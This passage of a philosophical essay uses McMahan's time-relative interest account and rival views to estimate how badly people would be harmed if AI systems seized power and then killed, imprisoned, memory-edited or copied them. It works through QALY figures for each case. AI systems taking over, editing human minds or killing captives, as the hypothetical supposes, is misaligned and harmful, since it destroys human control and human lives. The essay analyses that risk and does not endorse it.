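Holtug (2011), in *Killing and the Time-relative Interest Account*, objects that the time-relative interest account has the implications for killing that McMahan draws from it only if we accept an implausible "actualist" view. On that view, satisfying a future interest matters morally only if that interest will actually exist.

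Actualism has an awkward result when applied to custody. If the AI systems are going to spare the 30-year-old, her interests at 400 and at 900 will exist and custody will satisfy them, so sparing her does her an enormous amount of good. If they are going to kill her, those interests will never exist, and she loses only 25 by dying. So her loss from being killed would be moderate if the AI systems actually killed her and huge if they didn't, and it's hard to see how going through with the killing could make it less bad.

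McMahan's point about contraception gives him a reason to leave out interests that will never exist. But the 30-year-old already exists, and the later interests would be hers. Someone who judges outcomes only by how they affect particular people can count what she would have wanted at 400 and ignore what unconceived people would have wanted. However, newborns and fetuses with functioning brains also exist, so the strong interests they would form as adults would count too. McMahan's explanation of why an infant's death is a lesser misfortune would then fail.

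If later interests do count, we also need to know how to combine them. The philosopher Richard Chappell points out that simply adding them up gives absurd results. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old both die with twenty equally happy years ahead of them. The 40-year-old has had twice as long to have an interest in those years, so adding up his interest at every moment would make his death a far greater harm. If he had sprung into existence a year ago with the same memories and character, his death would be a much smaller harm, even though his future would be the same.

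Adding would also distort the value of long custody. If ties fade by 2% a year, and we ignore the weak ties of infancy, a year at age 700 would count more than twice as much as a year at 31, only because she had been looking forward to it for longer.

Chappell suggests that we count each event once, at the strength of the strongest interest the person ever has in it. This is usually the interest the person has when the event happens. But if a woman's injury before birth makes her lame at 40, we count it by how much she minds at 40. Chappell accepts McMahan's point that an early death prevents later interests from arising, so he doesn't count those interests.

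But suppose someone is persuaded by Holtug and does count the interests a person would have later in life, using Chappell's rule to count only the strongest interest in each year instead of adding them up. The 30-year-old's strongest interest in any year of custody is the one she would have during that year, when her tie to it is complete, so every year counts in full. Long custody is then worth 700 to her, an ordinary life is worth 45, and the newborn's ordinary life is worth 73, the same as by plain subtraction. Fading ties can make a very long life count for little only if her view at 30 has an authority that her view at 400 lacks.

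## Survival that changes the person

A person's psychological ties to her distant future usually weaken slowly, as she forgets things and changes her mind. AI systems could cut them overnight. They might erase captives' memories of the old world to stop their grief, or change their desires so that nobody wanted to resist. They might scan each person's brain, run a copy and dispose of the body. Someone would live on in each case, but the person who was alive before the takeover may gain little from that.

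Greenblatt counts people as dead if AI systems rewired them into someone extremely different. Under plain subtraction, they are alive and each further year of their lives counts in full. McMahan's account gives an answer between these two, and his main reason comes from a thought experiment about a medical treatment.

### A cure that costs the patient her past

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan describes a disease that will kill a 20-year-old within five years, without pain or disability. A treatment always cures it, but also wipes out all her memories and transforms her character. Treated patients nearly always go on to long and happy lives, guided by values very different from their old ones. With the treatment, she can expect about sixty more years, and those years alone would be better than her whole life without it.

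If only the amount of life gained mattered, the patient should obviously accept the treatment. McMahan thinks most people would at least doubt that accepting was wise, and many would firmly oppose it. The sixty years would be hers, because the same brain would still be conscious, but the woman living them would be a stranger to the patient who made the choice. He concludes that a person's interest in surviving depends partly on how much of her mental life survives with her.

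The formula from the running example shows roughly how weak the tie must be for refusal to make sense. With ties fading at 2% a year, five ordinary years are worth 4.8 QALYs to her now, and sixty would be worth 34.9 if the treatment didn't affect her mind. So refusing is better for her only if the treatment cuts her tie to less than about 14% of its former strength. Someone who finds the choice close is implicitly putting the tie near 14%.

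But people might hesitate for other reasons. The patient may be thinking of her parents, whom she would no longer recognise, or of a book she could finish in five years. A cleaner test would use a patient with no family or unfinished work. If most people then accepted the treatment, their earlier reluctance would be weak evidence about the patient's ties to her later self.

McMahan also discusses a real patient, the musician Clive Wearing. A brain infection in 1985 took away nearly all his memories and left him unable to remember anything new for more than a minute or so. He filled diaries with entries saying he was awake for the first time. McMahan thinks Wearing has much less basis for concern about his own future than someone who does nothing but watch television, because the viewer's days are at least connected to one another.

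A captive whose memory AI systems erased once would differ from Wearing, since she could make new friends and remember them. Suppose they erased her memory at 30 and killed her at 35. If by then she had formed ties of normal strength to her new future, she would lose 13.8 QALYs, with life in custody given a quality weight of 0.5. So even if the erasure left her with little to lose at 30, the loss from killing her would soon become large again. If the AI systems erased her memory every day, the loss might stay small.

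### Cutting the tie to a fifth

If custody weakens the 30-year-old's tie to her future to a fifth of its normal strength from the first day, her 45 years at a weight of 0.5 are worth about 3.0 to her, down from 14.8 when ties merely faded. She therefore loses only about 3.0 if the AI systems kill her instead of sparing and altering her. The table gives the result for other strengths.

| Tie left after alteration | Lost through the takeover | Lost by being killed afterwards |
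|---|---|---|
| 1 (no alteration) | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 29.7 | 0 |

On the life comparative account, she loses 22.5 through the takeover and 22.5 by being killed in every row, because ties don't count on that account. The two accounts therefore differ on how much she would benefit if someone persuaded AI systems to spare people they still planned to alter. On McMahan's account, someone with influence over the AI systems might do more for her by preventing the alteration, from which she loses 11.9, than by preventing the killing of people already marked for alteration.

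Some alterations would weaken the tie less. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, defines radical change as a change in several of a person's core values or in some deeper feature of her psychology, such as her personality. Making a fierce and sceptical captive docile would meet that definition even if she remembered everything, whereas erasing only her memories of the week of the takeover would not.

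The speed of the change may matter too. McMahan discusses a man in the early stages of dementia who has reason to care about himself next month, when he will have reason to care about himself the month after, and so on until the last stages. Some of his concern carries over from the first month to the last, even if nothing connects the two directly. If AI systems took ten years to reduce the 30-year-old's tie to a fifth, her custody would be worth about 4.4 to her at the start instead of 3.0, and perhaps more if the indirect connection also counts.

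People also change without anybody altering them, and McMahan considers whether his account implies that they should avoid growing wiser, because growing wiser cuts ties to their old selves. He replies that improvement usually results from a person's own efforts. The link between wanting to become more patient and becoming more patient can make a life more unified than staying the same would. A captive who asked the AI systems to dull her grief might keep a link of this kind, but not if they altered her without asking.

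### Contentment by editing desires

AI systems could make captives content by removing the desires that custody frustrates. By plain subtraction, this might benefit them greatly. If it raised the 30-year-old's quality weight from 0.5 to 1, her custody would be worth 45 instead of 22.5, and the whole loss from the takeover would disappear. On McMahan's account, if the editing also cut her psychological tie to her future self to a fifth of its strength, custody would be worth 5.9 to her beforehand instead of 14.8. Her new life would have to be two and a half times as good as an ordinary one to match the 14.8.

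McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, gives a reason to think that removing a desire can be a loss in itself. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone with an itch doesn't care whether she scratches it or it just goes away. But someone who wants to raise her daughter has a reason to go on living, and it would be no comfort to her that she could stop wanting it. McMahan argues that desires like hers need to be satisfied, and that removing them is no substitute, except when people wish they didn't have them. So AI systems would benefit a captive by removing a craving for alcohol that she hated, but not by removing her love of her country.

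People who abandon a goal don't usually harm their younger selves by failing to achieve it. But McKerlie points out that a patient with Alzheimer's disease never reconsidered her goals. The disease destroyed her ability to think about them, so they may still have some bearing on how her life should go. AI systems that deleted a captive's wish for self-government would resemble the disease, because she wouldn't have reconsidered that wish herself.

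Her new pleasures still have some worth. McMahan imagines a teenager so hostile to the concerns of middle age that he would rather die young than come to share them. McMahan thinks that if he did die young, he would still lose the goods he would have come to value. In the same way, the 30-year-old might be horrified by the placid woman AI systems intend to turn her into and still have some interest in that woman's happiness. However, McMahan also thinks that losing a good is worse for someone who already wanted it. This gives a second reason, besides the weak tie, to count those pleasures for less than the life she had planned.

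### Suffering after the change

Altering a captive may reduce the badness of cruel treatment much less than it reduces the value of later benefits to her. McMahan's case of torture after total erasure suggested that a person can reasonably fear imminent agony even if only continuity of consciousness connects her to it, though that connection gives her little reason to care about later benefits.

Suppose the 30-year-old's custody begins with torture at a quality weight of −10 and continues at 0.5 for the rest of the 45 years. If the AI systems leave her mind alone, the later years outweigh up to about a year and a half of torture. If they first cut her tie to her later self to a fifth of its strength, and her reason to fear the torture stays as strong as before, the later years outweigh only about three and a half months of it. So altering her mind this way makes it more likely that being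 killed would be better for her than being spared.

McMahan's claim about fear doesn't cover mild misery spread over decades, and he thinks the same bare tie gives people little reason to be concerned about their own distant harms either. But his claims about other people's reasons go further. On the version of his account that discounts only future goods, a weak tie doesn't reduce the moral reason to prevent suffering. In his 2023 essay, he adds that the identity of the person affected matters less for suffering than for benefits. Giving a 60-year-old another twenty years seems more important than arranging for a longer-lived person to be born in place of a shorter-lived one. But the reason to spare an existing person from agony is at most somewhat stronger than the reason to arrange for a person without that agony to be born in place of one with it.

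Someone acting for the captives might therefore discount the good years after alteration but count the bad years as before. If good custody is worth 3.0 to the 30-year-old and bad custody at −0.25 still counts as −7.4, sparing her does more harm than good once the chance of bad custody exceeds 29%. Without alteration, the threshold was two in three.

The case for treating pain and pleasure so differently rests on reactions that may be unreliable. McMahan himself suspects that people who fear what will happen after the last psychological link has gone may be unknowingly relying on the belief that they are living organisms and that identity is what matters. We can test these reactions by replacing the torture with an afternoon of bliss. Someone who would look forward to the bliss almost as much as she would dread an afternoon of equally intense pain should think that alteration leaves much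 of the value of good custody intact.

### Keeping a copy

A copy raises the opposite problem, because the person's memories, character and desires continue but her brain doesn't. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a person's body, destroys it, and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. He thought the original has as much reason to care about this replica as anyone has to care about herself tomorrow. McMahan thinks she has no such reason. She might care about the replica as she would about a sister, but he thinks concern for one's own future is rational only if the same parts of the brain keep working.

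Suppose AI systems kill the 30-year-old and run a copy of her in custody for 45 years, with each year weighted at 0.5. If Parfit is right, she loses nothing by being copied, and with ties fading at 2% she loses the same 14.8 as if she had lived in custody herself. If McMahan is right, she loses the full 29.7, and the copy's good life doesn't make up for any of it. Plain subtraction also depends on whether the copy is her, because it compares lives belonging to the same person. She loses 22.5 if the copy is her and 45 if it isn't. Parfit regarded that question as a choice about how to use the words "same person", and it would be odd for the size of her loss to depend on such a choice.

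McMahan tests the disagreement with two cases. In the first, the army makes a replica of a soldier before a mission that means certain death, and lets the soldier decide in advance which of them will go. Someone choosing only for his own sake would presumably send the replica, though on Parfit's view it should make no difference to him. In the second, a missile is about to destroy the Pentagon, and an employee has just enough time to send a scan of herself to Alaska, where a machine will build her replica. Most people think this is better than dying and leaving no replica.

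McMahan finds these reactions hard to reconcile. But they may be compatible if the employee wants a replica for the same reasons that people make wills. The replica could look after her children and finish her work, so she could have reason to welcome it without thinking that she survives.

McMahan has a better argument against Parfit. Suppose a machine's operators try to create a person unlike anyone who ever lived, and by coincidence the result duplicates, cell for cell, a man who has just died. McMahan thinks that if an intended replica is as good as survival, this one must be too, because the only difference is what caused it. According to McMahan, Parfit later accepted in correspondence that the earlier and later mental states needn't be causally related. Few people would think that AI systems that had killed someone could rescue her by accidentally generating a mind like hers.

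Parfit's strongest case involves a surgeon who replaces a diseased brain with a hundred healthy duplicate parts. The brain survives if he swaps them one at a time, but not if he removes all the old parts before inserting any new ones. Parfit couldn't believe that this difference in order was the difference between life and death. McMahan replies that the pace matters. If one part is replaced every six months for fifty years, the brain continues, much as skin does while its cells turn over. At fifty parts a day it almost certainly doesn't, and at two a day for fifty days there may be no right answer. His cases involve duplicate brain tissue, but if electronic parts could do the same work, AI systems that moved people into machines over decades might preserve them where a scan would not.

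A copy that runs as software might not be conscious, whereas nobody doubts that Parfit's flesh-and-blood replicas are. If the software had no experiences, the 30-year-old would have lost everything on Parfit's view as well. McMahan doesn't claim to have refuted Parfit. He thinks both views fall within a limited range of reasonable ones, and he doesn't know how one would argue about the conflict between them.

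### Preferring the life one got

AI systems might instead leave the 30-year-old's mind alone. At 60 she could have a husband she met in custody and children born there, none of whom would have been in her life without the takeover. If asked whether she wished the takeover had never happened, she might say no.

A person can rationally prefer her actual life to a better one she could have had. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. His main example is a woman who refuses folic acid supplements and takes daily saunas during pregnancy, knowing that this raises the risk of spina bifida. Her daughter is born with a serious case. The condition affects whom the daughter meets, what work she does and whom she marries, so nearly everything she cares about as an adult would be missing from the healthier life. McMahan suggests that if she could see herself in that life, she might think, "That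 would not have been me!"

Adults face a weaker version of this problem. McMahan describes a woman of 60 who would have had a better life if she had gone to a different university. She is glad she didn't, because she would never have met the people she loves. Even so, choosing the other university was in her interest at the time. When something harms an adult, it frustrates strong interests she already has. A 30-year-old has a career, friends and perhaps a marriage when AI systems take over, and if she loses them, nothing she comes to love by 60 will give them back.

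So on McMahan's account her later contentment doesn't cancel the 14.8 she loses through the takeover. It does make her years in custody better, and the quality weight should reflect that. Reducing her loss again because she is glad of how things turned out would count the same happiness twice. Her gladness is also weak evidence about which life was better, since without the takeover she would probably have been just as attached to a different family. It would be even weaker evidence if the AI systems had edited her desires.

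One reason to give her interests at 30 priority over those she has at 60 is that the earlier ones existed whether or not the AI systems took over, while her interest in this particular husband exists only because they did. McMahan calls an interest like the one in her husband dependent on the act. He thinks some dependent interests still count, such as an interest in avoiding suffering. But AI systems could hardly justify seizing power by pointing to attachments that people formed only because of the seizure.

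The newborn is in the same position as the daughter with spina bifida. She has only weak interests when the takeover happens, and her later ones would grow up around her life in custody. McMahan would therefore say that custody makes her life as a whole less good but hardly frustrates her interests. If so, the figure of 36.5 QALYs, which counts half of every year from birth as lost, overstates her loss. This applies only to custody worth living in, because the daughter and the newborn both have what McMahan calls generic interests, such as avoiding suffering, which they would have had in any life.

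McKerlie questions this reasoning. When we judge that someone would have been better off overall in a different life, we let the facts about that life override her preference for her own. He sees no reason why they couldn't also override it when we judge her time-relative interests. A woman who grew up in custody needn't be wrong to love her family, and she might still have had an interest in freedom that she never noticed because of her upbringing. If McKerlie is right, the newborn's loss could be nearly as great as the subtraction implies. McMahan himself believes it is seriously wrong to injure a fetus in this way, and he explains the wrong by comparing it to bringing a worse-off person into existence instead of a better-off one.

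### What investigators would need to learn

Asking a survivor whether she is still the same person wouldn't settle much, because a perfect copy would have her memories and sincerely insist that it was her. Investigators would need to know whether her brain was still working and, if AI systems had replaced parts of it, how many years that took.

Investigators would need to examine an edited survivor's memory and character separately. McKerlie notes that some accounts of Alzheimer's patients find much of the old character and desires intact despite striking gaps in memory. A survivor who had forgotten her wedding but still had her old temper and loyalties might keep more than a fifth of her tie. Friends who knew her before the takeover could judge this better than she could, unless the AI systems had altered them too. Investigators could also test whether she remembered new people from one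 month to the next, which would show whether she was building a future she could lose.

None of this would settle how valuable a copy is to the original. Parfit and McMahan could agree on all the facts about her cells and memories and still disagree about whether the original had any reason, before the scan, to look forward to the copy's life.
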